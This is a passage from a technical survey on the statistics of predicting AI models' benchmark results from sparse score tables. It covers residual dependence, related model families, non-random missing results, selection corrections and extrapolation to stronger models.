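Accurate predictions for the listed settings can also miss the best score a model can reach. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% with a basic harness, 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with a harness from Latch. An evaluator who listed only the first two harnesses would have put the model's best score at 48.1%, even if every prediction were correct.

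Choosing the setting with the highest predicted score creates an error in the opposite direction, because the method has often overestimated that setting's score by chance. If 100 templates are equally good and their predicted scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest will be about five points too high on average. The evaluator can correct this by running the chosen template on new items, but no analysis of the grid can account for a better setting that nobody has tried. For evaluators testing whether a model could carry out a dangerous task, the highest confirmed score is therefore only a lower limit on the model's ability, and the budget may be better spent looking for better settings than filling more cells under the old ones.

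## When items overlap and models are related

Wang and Li point out that results in a grid can be correlated without violating conditional independence. The assumption fails only if a model's result on one item still helps predict its result on another once the model's latent values are known.

Related models don't necessarily break the assumption either. If a developer releases model B and a lightly fine-tuned copy with the same log-odds on every item, the copy adds nothing to the rank, and each of its results serves as a second result for B. A grid full of such relatives is easy to complete. But the extra rows provide little information about a model from another developer, so an evaluator who sees accurate predictions on this grid may wrongly expect the same accuracy for a model that has no near copy.

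The factors included in a fit determine whether results remain dependent after accounting for them. If some models misread a passage and fail all five questions about it, a fit with ability as its only factor treats each model's single misreading as five separate pieces of evidence of low ability. Adding a factor for reading this passage would solve the problem, but it requires estimating another number for every model. When the rank is limited, the fit may use one of its few factors for the passage and miss a skill that affects many more items.

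### Correlations between residuals

Psychometricians check for leftover dependence between items with Q3, a statistic that Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. After fitting the factor model, the analyst computes each cell's residual, which is the result (1 or 0) minus the fitted pass probability. Q3 for two items is the correlation between their residuals across AI models, and it should be near zero if the fitted factors explain the dependence between the items. Analysts often subtract the average Q3 over all item pairs to get the adjusted Q3, and treat values above 0.2 or 0.3 as warning signs.

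In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted a one-ability model to results from more than 3,000 AI models, then calculated Q3 for five benchmarks. The one-ability model included a minimum pass probability to allow for guessing.

| Benchmark | Average Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.2 | Above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
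| ARC (science questions) | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun resolution) | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that conditional independence holds reasonably well, and suggest that the exceptions come from shared templates or topics. The low values are good evidence of this for items like these, most of which are separate short questions. But before fitting the model, they removed items only weakly correlated with the total score, which may have removed some of the misfit too. A small share of pairs can also involve many items. If the 2.1% applies across all 627 TruthfulQA items they kept, each item is linked this strongly to 13 others on average.

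Even a tiny average correlation matters when an evaluator adds up many items. If m quantities have equal variances and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is larger than it would be under independence by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 100 items and a residual correlation of 0.011, the design effect is about 2.1, so the variance of a model's average score around its predicted value would be about twice what the fit implies. The same correlation is negligible when predicting a single cell.

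### Dependence across benchmarks

Fitting several benchmarks together is a harder test of the assumption. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six latent structures, including a single general ability, a separate ability for each benchmark, and a general ability combined with benchmark-specific ones. For each structure, they tested how quickly the fit would improve if the residuals of two items could correlate. They repeated the analysis on 400 random selections of items to separate stable patterns from chance.

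Some dependence remained under all six structures, and all six underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks are related. Benchmark names were also a poor guide to which items belong together. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the items among the six benchmarks and refitted the structure with a general ability and unrelated benchmark-specific ones, its comparative fit index fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. (Analysts usually consider 0.95 or more a good fit.)

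An influence missing from the fit, such as a model's tendency to follow the required answer format, can produce this pattern. Suppose this tendency has variance v across models, and one unit of it raises the latent values of two items by c₁ and c₂. Leaving it out creates a residual covariance of c₁·c₂·v between the items, even if their content is unrelated. Adding one factor to the fit would absorb this covariance for every affected item. A high residual correlation therefore shows that the fit is missing something, but not whether the two questions are near-duplicates.

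The evidence is mixed on whether this dependence is serious. For the same structure, the root mean square error of approximation, another index of fit, was 0.049, which is within the traditional limit of 0.06. Tests based on thousands of models can also detect correlations too weak to matter. Despite the remaining dependence, this structure gave held-out passes a higher predicted probability than held-out fails about 95% of the time. Leftover dependence therefore seems less of a problem for predicting single cells than for judging how certain a total score is.

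### Shared seeds, shared prompts and answer letters

Evaluators can create dependence between questions by the way they run a test. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had individual models answer the same benchmark 30 to 100 times and looked for questions that a model got right or wrong on the same passes. A model's knowledge doesn't change between passes, so any such pattern must come from something the questions share within a pass.

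The test uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between questions. The largest eigenvalue measures the strongest shared pattern, and random-matrix theory gives a limit that it should rarely exceed by much through chance alone. For 173 questions and 100 passes, the limit is 5.36. No eigenvalue exceeded it in 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed. In simulations with the same 173 questions, the test always detected a weak influence shared by all of them. At least three quarters of the time, it missed an influence shared by only nine. The result is good evidence against widespread dependence in these runs, but not against dependence within small clusters of questions.

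Strong patterns appeared in all three runs where the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. With a shared seed, every question receives the same random numbers, so a draw that favours "B" on one question also favours "B" on every other question where the model gives its answer at the same step. With shared worked examples, one model copied their answer letters.

Using one seed for a whole benchmark, perhaps to make the run reproducible, can break conditional independence without changing any cell's pass probability. The problem may not show in the total score, because a random draw that favours answer "B" helps on questions where B is correct and hurts on others. Giving each answer its own seed prevents this dependence. Worked examples also cause dependence when the set changes between runs but the grid records all the runs under one setting. A set that stays the same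 in every run is part of the prompt setting and doesn't cause dependence.

Ali also compared 24 models on 500 questions from MMLU. Each model answered every question four times, with the correct answer at a different letter each time. After overall skill, the strongest pattern in the original order followed the position of the correct answer. When the answer moved to a new letter, the question's place in the pattern correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the places of questions whose answers were originally at that letter, but only at −0.06 to 0.16 with its own original place.

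Most of this pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies in the original order. Removing that model lowered the second eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, while removing any other model left the eigenvalue above 47. A low-rank fit could therefore use a whole factor to capture one model's answer bias, and an evaluator might mistake that factor for a skill.

Counting a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements removed most of the effect. The remaining dependence was barely significant (p = 0.026 and 0.041 under two one-skill statistical models). The 24 AI models included four groups of close siblings, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. When Ali kept only one model from each group, the dependence was no longer significant, whichever one he kept. Removing the same number of other models at random never made it non-significant.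 Apparent links between items can therefore come from counting almost the same model twice.

This doesn't show that the 24 models differ in only one skill. In simulations, the test detected a second skill on the science and mathematics questions over 90% of the time when that skill was as strong as the first, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as strong.

### Models that fail together

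The Q3 calculation can also compare models, by correlating two models' residuals across items. Among the 276 pairs in Ali's data, the two highest correlations were between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini and between the two Llama 8B models. The fitted abilities and difficulties didn't fully explain why these related models passed and failed the same questions.

Larger studies have measured similarity by the wrong answers that models choose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. They used data from two leaderboards:

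| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Difference if both models are from one company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |

The last row comes from a regression that also controls for accuracy and, for the Hugging Face models, features such as architecture. Among the Hugging Face models, sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Grouping models by company can also miss close relatives. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

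These figures are only indirect evidence about a pass/fail grid, because the grid doesn't record which wrong option a model chose. Two models could fail independently and still choose the same option whenever both fail. Unrelated models can also choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible, so random choice is a low baseline for agreement.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a better baseline. Tieman and Markou ran 38 models five times on questions from ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting the wrong options were. They scored how often the pair gave the same wrong answer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

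They tried to predict this score from the models' answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts. If two models write in similar patterns, a compression program can store their answers together in less space than separately. After a correction for how often each character appears, the average score fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference on its own, with average scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends of the range.

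The relationship is consistent but weak. After controlling for capability and similarity in meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the shared failure reflects questions that are hard for every model, which item difficulties would explain. Still, evaluators can use the method to look for related models when developers don't disclose their training data.

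### How much information related models carry

The design effect also shows how much related models reduce the information in a grid. The 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's score matrix come from 13 developers, an average of about 6.5 each. Suppose that every developer had the same number of models, and that prediction errors had a correlation of 0.5 between models from the same developer and zero between developers. The design effect would then be about 3.7, and the 84 models would give as much information about the average error as about 22 independent models. The 0.5 is only an illustration. A correlation of 0.1 would make the equivalent number about 54, and 0.9 would make it about 14.

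The real families differ greatly in size. OpenAI has 20 of the table's 84 models, Google has 12, and three developers have one each. If models in the same family have a correlation of 0.5, a simple average over all 84 is only as informative as an average over about 14 independent models, because the large families dominate it. Giving less weight to each model from a large family raises this number to about 20. Adding more models from the same 13 developers could never raise it above 26, because at this correlation a family of any size counts as at most two independent models.

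The same calculation applies to an item's difficulty. If ten results near a 50% pass rate all come from one family and their residuals have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the standard error in log-odds rises from 0.63 to about 1.5. An evaluator who can run an item only ten times should therefore spread the runs over as many families as possible.

These losses apply when the evaluator wants to learn about models in general. The correlation helps when the evaluator wants to predict the results of another model in the same family.

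### How relatives leak into a held-out test

When an evaluator tests a method by hiding cells at random, the results of closely related models usually stay visible. If model B's result on item 3 is hidden, for example, the method can still use the result of B's fine-tuned copy on that item. Suppose 80% of the hidden cells have a visible result like this, and the method predicts 95% of those cells correctly but only 70% of the others. Its measured accuracy is then 90%. That figure is fair for another fine-tune of a known model, but 20 points too high for the first model from a new developer.

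Overlapping benchmarks cause the same problem in the columns. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged near-duplicates, which reduced their collection from 188 models and 316 benchmarks to 181 models and 304 benchmarks. But many closely related benchmarks remained, including several years of the AIME mathematics contest and two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Their search for informative benchmarks sometimes selected two from the same series. They explain that the second helps by averaging out noise in the first rather than by measuring a new ability.

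Zeng and Papailiopoulos designed several tests of how much BenchPress relies on such relatives. In each test, they predict the same hidden scores with and without some of the related data:

- To test for strong neighbours, they hide every benchmark whose correlation with the target is at least 0.85 across shared models.
- To test how much data the link needs, they keep the models that have scores on both the target and its closest neighbour, and hide three quarters of the neighbour's scores for those models.
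- To test for shared subject matter, they hide every benchmark in the target's category, such as all the other mathematics tests. They do this for 43 benchmarks, with ten random splits each.

They list neighbouring benchmarks and similar peer models among the factors that affect how predictable a score is, and they also consider whether the developer matters. The direct way to check the developer's effect is to leave out every other model made by the target model's developer, as Helm and colleagues did when they predicted scores from the text of past answers.

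Error rises after such masking partly because hiding any benchmarks or models leaves less data to fit, not only because it removes leakage. The 0.85 threshold can also remove unrelated benchmarks, since two unrelated benchmarks that share only five models have about a 3% chance of reaching it. To separate the effect of leakage from that of losing data, an evaluator can also hide the same number of scores from unrelated benchmarks and compare the errors. Ali's random removal of other models served the same purpose.

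### Leaving out one family at a time

The most direct way to find out how well a method predicts an unfamiliar model is leave-one-family-out testing:

1. Group the models into families.
2. Choose a target model, and hide all the results of its relatives.
3. Hide the target's own results too, except for the few that an evaluator would have for a new model.
4. Choose the rank and other settings, and fit the model, using only the remaining data.
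5. Predict the target's hidden results and record the errors.
6. Repeat this for every model, average the errors within each family, and then average over families.

Choosing the rank inside the loop matters because a rank chosen on the full grid may already reflect the hidden family. Averaging within each family before averaging across families keeps a developer with 20 models from counting 20 times as much as a developer with one. The same procedure works for items grouped by shared passage, template, code repository or contest series.

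Li and colleagues carried out one such test on ARC. They withheld all 321 models in the Mixtral family, estimated the item parameters from the other 3,296 models, and then gave the withheld models a short adaptive test. The average error in the models' predicted scores rose from about 3.3 percentage points with a random split to about 4.4. This increase is modest, but it may be larger on a sparse grid, because here each withheld model still answered at least 30 items and thousands of other models had answered every item. The two splits also tested different models, so the missing relatives may not explain all of the difference. The test covered only one family, and withholding Mixtral doesn't remove the other models released by its developer, Mistral AI.

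How an evaluator defines a family can change the result. Models can be grouped by developer, base model, architecture or training data, and a merged model can belong to two families. Grouping by architecture alone is probably not enough. Hardy and colleagues found that which account submitted a model and whether the model was still available together explained about 9% of the variance in leaderboard scores, compared with 4% for architecture. They attribute this to differences such as training data and tuning methods. Evaluators can look for related models that were labeled as separate families by correlating the models' residuals or comparing their writing, then rerun the test with those models in the same family.

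The right split depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. To predict the next version of a model already in the grid, the evaluator should keep the earlier versions in the training data, since they will be available in practice. To predict a new developer's first model, the evaluator should hide whole families. In a table like Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, the average error then covers only 13 families, three of which have a single model, so the evaluator should also report the error for each family.

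## When the empty cells are not a random sample

A held-out test hides only cells that somebody chose to run and publish. Evaluators want to predict the cells that nobody ran or whose results nobody released, and those results may differ. The size of the prediction error depends on why those cells are empty.

### Why cells stay empty

Many cells are empty because evaluation takes a lot of compute. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites a figure of 4,200 GPU-hours for running a single large model on HELM. Other cells are empty because of timing. Evaluators can't run a benchmark released in 2026 on a model that its developer withdrew in 2025, and they tend to drop an old benchmark once new models get nearly everything right. The owner of a private test set also decides which models may take it, and developers choose which results to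 publish.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found signs of several of these causes in their score matrix. Newer models often have scores on different benchmarks from older ones, and a single announcement can fill dozens of cells, as when Moonshot reported 43 benchmark results for Kimi K2.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the share of scores from a model's own developer at about half in one place and about four fifths in another. The larger figure may include scores that developers published for their rivals' models. Under either figure, developers' choices shape much of the table.

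In Every Eval Ever, where only 15% of model–benchmark pairs have results, 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common. That share would be about 44% if each of the 36 benchmarks had an independent 15% chance of being run on each model, so the results are more clustered than they would be by chance. Helm and colleagues also found that on 26 of 33 tasks, the models tested had answered almost exactly the same questions, so for most tasks a model has either a full set of results or none. On the other seven tasks, all of which collect head-to-head comparisons of models, two models shared between 27% and 66% of their questions on average.

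Gaps due to cost or dates often depend on facts anyone can look up, so an analyst can allow for them. A result left out because it was poor is missing not at random, and this may not be detectable from the grid alone.

### Uneven sampling

Suppose every cell has some chance of being run, but some are much more likely to be run than others. The plain nuclear-norm method can then fail, because it sets one limit for the whole grid and the fit can use up that limit where the results are concentrated.

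Suppose a dataset covers 100 models and 1,000 items, and half of its results come from repeated runs of 20 popular models on 20 popular items. With rank three and α = 1, the nuclear-norm limit is about 548. Matching a random pattern of +1 and −1 latent values in those 400 cells uses only about 76 of that. The method could therefore fit half of the data, including its noise, with 86% of the limit left over, and still learn nothing useful about the other cells.

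The max-norm rules this out. Its limit in the same example is √3, or about 1.7, and the random pattern has a max-norm of at least 3.8. Adding more models and items around the popular block doesn't lower that value, because the max-norm depends on the longest vectors rather than their total size. Srebro and Salakhutdinov (2010) proposed another solution, the weighted trace norm, which multiplies each row and column by the square root of its share of the results before adding up the singular values. Patterns in heavily sampled cells therefore add more to the norm. In this example, if the other half of the results are spread evenly, the random pattern would have a weighted trace norm of about 2.1, above the limit of 1.7.

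Cai and Zhou's max-norm method keeps the square-root rate for any sampling probabilities. But its guarantee, like Ghadermarzy and colleagues' basic bound for tensors, applies to an error that weights each cell by its chance of being observed. Suppose a fifth of the cells receive 90% of the results, and the squared error is 0.01 in those cells and 1 in the rest. The weighted error is 0.11, while the unweighted average is 0.80.

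A method with a better guarantee doesn't always predict better. *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (Ma and Chen, 2019) compared several methods on Coat, a set of ratings that 290 people gave to 300 coats. People chose which coats to rate for the training data, while the test data used coats assigned at random. Soft-Impute, which ignores uneven sampling, had a mean squared error of 1.06, lower than the max-norm method (1.17) and the weighted trace norm (1.40). The ratings were on a five-point scale, so the methods could rank differently on pass/fail data.

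### Models with nothing in common

When whole blocks are missing, some models may have no link to others. To check for this, an evaluator can draw a network with a point for each model and each item, and a line from each model to every item it has attempted. Two models are linked if a path connects them, even if they have no items in common. For example, if models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, then B links A to C.

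If the network splits into separate groups, no amount of data within the groups can put them on one scale. The groups are like two test forms with no shared items, whose students can't be compared even under the Rasch model.

The groups need stronger links when the statistical model includes several skills. In a general rank-r table, each group's results determine the numbers for its AI models only up to a mixture of the r patterns. Matching the mixtures across two groups takes at least r shared AI models, or r shared items, whose numbers differ enough to tell the patterns apart. One shared AI model is enough to compare overall ability under the Rasch model, but not to tell whether "coding" in one group of benchmarks is the same skill as "coding" in the other.

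Long chains are also less precise than direct links. If each link estimates the difference between two groups with an independent standard error of 0.3 in log-odds, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.6. A model that passes every item on an old benchmark and fails every item on a new one links the two benchmarks, but its results set no upper limit on how much harder the new one is. This is a risk when evaluators replace a benchmark only after models have saturated it.

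Software may not warn the evaluator, because a fit can still produce numbers for unlinked groups. BenchPress, for example, rescales each benchmark to have mean zero among the models that took it. Suppose ten old models took only old benchmarks and ten frontier models took only new ones. Because of the rescaling, a typical model in either group has an offset of about zero, so BenchPress would predict, without any evidence, that a typical frontier model scores about as well as a typical old model on the old benchmarks.

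The simplest remedy is to run the same small set of items on every model. For 100 models and 20 items, this takes 2,000 runs. The items should cover a wide range of difficulty, so that few models pass or fail all of them.

If new runs are impossible, the text of past answers can link models that were tested on different questions. Helm and colleagues prove that when no two models have answered the same question, a method that compares models' answers only on identical questions can do no better than predict the average score. Their own method also compares answers to similar questions, and it can do better if the answers carry information about the score. However, their bound on the error in a model's position grows with the inverse square of the average similarity between the questions that two models answered, so halving that similarity makes the bound four times as large. In place of the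 missing measurement, the method also assumes that models which answer similarly will score similarly on a benchmark that only one of them has taken.

### When the result decides whether anyone sees it

Suppose models' scores on a benchmark follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and developers publish only the scores above 60. The published scores average 68 and the hidden ones average 52. An evaluator who fills each gap with the published average will overestimate the hidden scores by 16 points on average.

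Collecting more published scores doesn't reduce the bias, because their average stays at 68. The usual held-out test, which hides some published scores and predicts them from the others, wouldn't reveal the bias, because the hidden scores are all above 60 too.

The bias shrinks when publication depends only partly on the score. If the correlation between the score and the tendency to publish is 0.5 rather than 1, and developers still publish half of the scores, the published scores average 64 and the hidden ones 56. A model's other results reduce the bias only as far as they predict the hidden score. If they explained nearly all of the variation in that score, little bias would remain.

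An evaluator who can run some of the unpublished cells can measure the bias directly. In the original example, a random sample of 25 hidden scores would estimate their average with a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is easily small enough to detect a gap of 16 points. The sample has to be random because choosing the cells that are easiest to run could introduce a new bias. Without such a sample, any correction depends on assumptions about why the results are missing.

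### Weighting by the chance of being observed

One common correction gives more weight to results that were less likely to be observed. A result with a 10% chance of being observed counts ten times, because it represents itself and nine similar cells that stayed empty. This removes the bias in the measured error if the chances are correct and each cell's chance doesn't depend on the random part of its result.

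Evaluators don't know the chance that each cell gets filled, but Ma and Chen show how to estimate it from the pattern of filled cells. They make a second table with a 1 for every filled cell and a 0 for every empty one. This table has no gaps, so they can use Davenport and colleagues' one-bit method to estimate each cell's chance of being filled. They then fit the original data, dividing each filled cell's squared error by that cell's estimated chance.

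The method requires the log-odds of being observed to have a limited nuclear norm, as they would if a few features of models and benchmarks explained which models are tested on which benchmarks. Every cell must also have some chance of being observed, and whether one cell is filled must not affect whether another is. Benchmark data violate the last two conditions, because some developers never run their models on certain benchmarks and a release post fills a whole row of cells at once.

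The guarantee is also weak for tables of ordinary size. Ma and Chen bound the mean squared error of the estimated chances of being observed by 4eτ(1/√m + 1/√n), where m and n are the numbers of rows and columns, e is about 2.718, and τ is the limit on the nuclear norm divided by √(mn). If a single pattern explains the log-odds of being observed and those log-odds lie between −3 and 3, τ can be 3. A square table then needs more than about 4,200 rows and 4,200 columns for the bound to fall below 1, the largest possible error.

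On the randomly assigned Coat ratings, weighting had mixed effects on the mean squared error:

| Method | Without weights | With estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Soft-Impute | 1.064 | 0.998 |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | 1.203 | 1.202 |
| SVD++ | 1.208 | 1.248 |
| Max-norm | 1.168 | 1.471 |
| Weighted trace norm | 1.396 | 1.396 |

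Weighting helped Soft-Impute, hurt two methods and made almost no difference to the other three. Results were also mixed on MovieLens, where weighting reduced the error of plain SVD from 0.862 to 0.821 but raised that of the max-norm method from 0.911 to 0.977. Users also chose which movies to rate in the MovieLens test set, so Coat gives better evidence of accuracy on cells that nobody would have filled.

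### When the chance depends on the true value

Bhattacharya and Chatterjee (2021), in *Matrix Completion with Data-Dependent Missingness Probabilities*, study a case closer to selective publication, in which the chance of seeing a cell is an unknown function of its true value. The function is the same for the whole table.

The method scales all values to lie between −1 and 1 and puts a zero in every empty cell. A low-rank approximation of this table estimates each cell's true value multiplied by its chance of being observed. A second approximation, made from a table with 1 for each observed cell and 0 for each empty one, estimates the chance alone. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives an estimate of the true value. If a cell's true value is 0.5 and its chance of being observed is 40%, the two approximations should give about 0.2 and 0.4, and their ratio is about 0.5.

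Bhattacharya and Chatterjee prove that the error tends to zero as the table grows if the rank stays bounded and a cell's chance of being filled is a smooth function of its true value and never zero for values that occur in the table. A strict rule such as "publish only above 60" fails the last condition. For pass/fail results, coded as 1 and −1, the true value is a rescaled pass probability, so the low-rank condition applies to the probabilities, not the log-odds.

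The method allows the chance that a cell is filled to depend on the true value, but not on the noise in the recorded result. This restriction matters little for an average over hundreds of items, where the recorded score is close to the true one, but much more for single outcomes. If a model has a 50% chance of passing a task and its developer publishes the attempt only when it passes, whether the cell is filled depends on luck, and the method can't correct for that.

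In simulations with 500 × 500 tables, their method had a mean squared error of 0.007 at rank four, compared with 0.060 for a method that ignores the selection. With 100 × 100 tables of rank seven, their method's error was 0.123, about a third of the error from predicting zero everywhere. These tables had no noise, and every cell had at least a 30% chance of being observed.

Benchmark tables are much emptier, and the method may find nothing in them. It keeps only patterns whose strength exceeds about twice the square root of the larger dimension. This threshold is about 26 for Every Eval Ever, which has 165 models and 36 benchmarks with 15% of the cells filled. If the filled cells were scattered evenly, the strongest pattern in the table of 1s and 0s would have a strength of about 13, so the method would discard everything. Clustering makes the pattern stronger, but its strength can't exceed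 30 with so few cells filled.

### Selection models and the need for an instrument

In 1979 the economist James Heckman proposed modelling the selection and the outcome together. One equation predicts whether a result appears, and the other predicts the result itself. Each has an error term for what the recorded variables leave out, and the model estimates the correlation ρ between the two errors. For results that do appear,

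expected result = prediction from recorded variables + ρ · σ · λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome's error, and λ is larger when a result was less likely to appear. In the example with half of the scores published, λ is 0.80 and σ is 10. A correlation of 1 therefore raises the published average by 8 points, from 60 to 68. An analyst who can estimate ρ can subtract the last term and recover the true average of 60.

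Weighting can't do this even with perfectly known chances, because a weighted average of scores above 60 is always above 60. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) shows the same failure in simulations with ρ = 0.9 and an outcome error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table includes only the cases least likely to be observed. Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside intervals meant to contain 90% of them.

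| Method | Instrument available | Coverage | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, no correction | yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting with the true chances | yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, equations fitted in turn | yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman, equations fitted in turn | no | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman, equations fitted together | no | 84.7% | 0.582 |

An instrument is a variable that affects whether a result appears but has no effect on the result itself. For example, a lottery that decided which models a laboratory had time to test would be an instrument. Comparing models that were drawn with those that were not would then show how selection changes the published results. Without an instrument, the same variables predict both selection and outcome, and the analyst must rely on the exact shape of a normal curve to separate ρσλ from their ordinary effects. The output can then be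 misleading. In the last row of the table, coverage looks almost right only because the intervals are very wide, and the predictions are still off by more than one standard deviation.

Howe also tried the correction on benchmark tables from Papers with Code, a former public collection of machine-learning results. Each table covered the eight datasets that papers on a task reported most often, and none had an instrument. In eight of 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of 1 or −1, a standard sign that the data can't determine it. The other estimates had different signs. One was 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition datasets, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish better results, while the estimate for machine translation was −0.90, which suggests the opposite. Applying the correction to a public leaderboard today could therefore raise or lower the predictions,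 depending on the table.

Howe suggests page limits at publication venues and datasets' release dates as possible instruments. Release dates seem doubtful for AI benchmarks because newer benchmarks are often harder and newer models are usually stronger, so dates may affect scores as well as which cells get measured. Choosing at random which empty cells to run would be safer, and the results would also provide a direct measure of the bias.

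### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

New models often have several of these problems at once. A frontier model has few results, often on benchmarks never run on older models, and its developer chose which results to publish. It may also be stronger than every model in the grid.

Zhang and colleagues tested how accurate predictions remain under that last difference. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. Each method estimated a target model's score on the whole benchmark from all the source models' results and the target's results on only 50 items, or 200 in some tests. They chose source and target models at random in one set of tests, and in the other they used the weakest half of the models as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

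| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of randomly chosen items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on randomly chosen items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Low-rank completion of raw results | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory with clustered items | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

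Past results helped predict how similar models would perform. For stronger models, low-rank completion had about three times the error of ignoring the other models and averaging the model's own results on the 50 items. With 200 items, low-rank completion compared even less favorably, because the simple average improved faster. A larger sample reduces random error, but most of the error here came from applying patterns among weak models to strong ones.

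The item response methods lost much less accuracy. They are closely related to the low-rank pass/fail model, while the completion method in the table treats 0s and 1s as ordinary numbers. The difference may arise because an ability scale in log-odds can extend beyond the models used to build it. But the item response methods still did slightly worse than the simple average of random items. Of the 11 methods, only the augmented estimator, which uses predictions to adjust the average of the items run, beat the simple average overall. It did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

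*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) reports the same reversal with newer methods. It uses seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 30 source models and a tenth of each benchmark's items. Its best method picks informative items that don't duplicate one another, then fits a regression on those items and pairs of them. The table gives root mean squared errors in points. In the last two columns, the targets are the strongest 30% of models.

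| Method | Similar models | Trained on weakest 70% | Trained on weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen items and regression | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Item response theory with clustered items | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Average of randomly chosen items | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Augmented estimator | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The middle column matters most in practice, because its target models start just where the source models end. Even in this ordinary case, the regression's error more than quadrupled. The regression put about 8% of pairs of models in the wrong order when the source and target models were similar, but 24% when it was trained on the weakest half and tested on the strongest models. Ranking models by their average on random items got about 12% of pairs wrong in both cases.

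One reason is that regression pulls predictions towards the average of the source models. Bowyer and colleagues saw this even among similar models, where their method predicted scores that were too low for the best and too high for the worst. If a fit captures only three quarters of each model's distance from the source average, its prediction will be 2 points too low for a model 8 points above that average, but 10 points too low for a model 40 points above it. Stronger models may also pass items that every source model failed, and past results contain almost no information about which of those items they will pass first.

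Predictions seem to suffer less when a model comes from a new developer than when it has a new level of ability. When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole families, such as Qwen or Llama, the regression's error hardly changed, at 1.9 points. For average scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly found that hiding the other models from the same developer didn't significantly change BenchPress's error at their 1% threshold, but hiding models with closely matching scores did, whoever made them. Predictions seem to depend on having models with similar score profiles in the table, and these can come from the same developer or from others.

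### Why BenchPress did better on later models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own test on later models looks far more encouraging. They predicted scores for 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, using only models released before each one, plus one, five or ten of its own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

As in the search for the best five benchmarks, these figures count every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. The models in the full table have 31 scores on average. For a model with 30 scores, revealing ten makes a third of the errors zero, so the reported median is the 25th percentile of the errors on hidden scores. With five revealed, it is the 40th percentile. If the errors follow a normal or exponential distribution, revealing ten scores instead of five would reduce the reported median from 4.83 to between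 2.7 and 2.9 even if the hidden scores became no easier to predict. Most of the apparent gain from the second five scores could therefore come from counting revealed scores as predictions. On the same assumptions, the median error on hidden scores would be about 9.6 points after one result, 6.2 to 6.6 after five and 5.4 to 6.2 after ten.

The test also leaves out hidden scores for which BenchPress could not produce a prediction, as would happen on a benchmark that no earlier model had taken. Developers often use such new benchmarks to show what a new model can do.

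Even after these adjustments, BenchPress didn't collapse as the regression methods did, largely because the tests differed. Every target in Zhang and colleagues' test was stronger than every source, but a later model isn't necessarily stronger, and a small one released in mid-2025 may fall well within the range of earlier large models. BenchPress could also learn from models released shortly before the target. In a separate test on the newest third of the table, with three scores revealed for each model, its predictions were significantly better when it learned from the middle third than from the oldest third. Finally, a median is little affected by the few models that go beyond what earlier models could do, where the other two studies found the largest errors.

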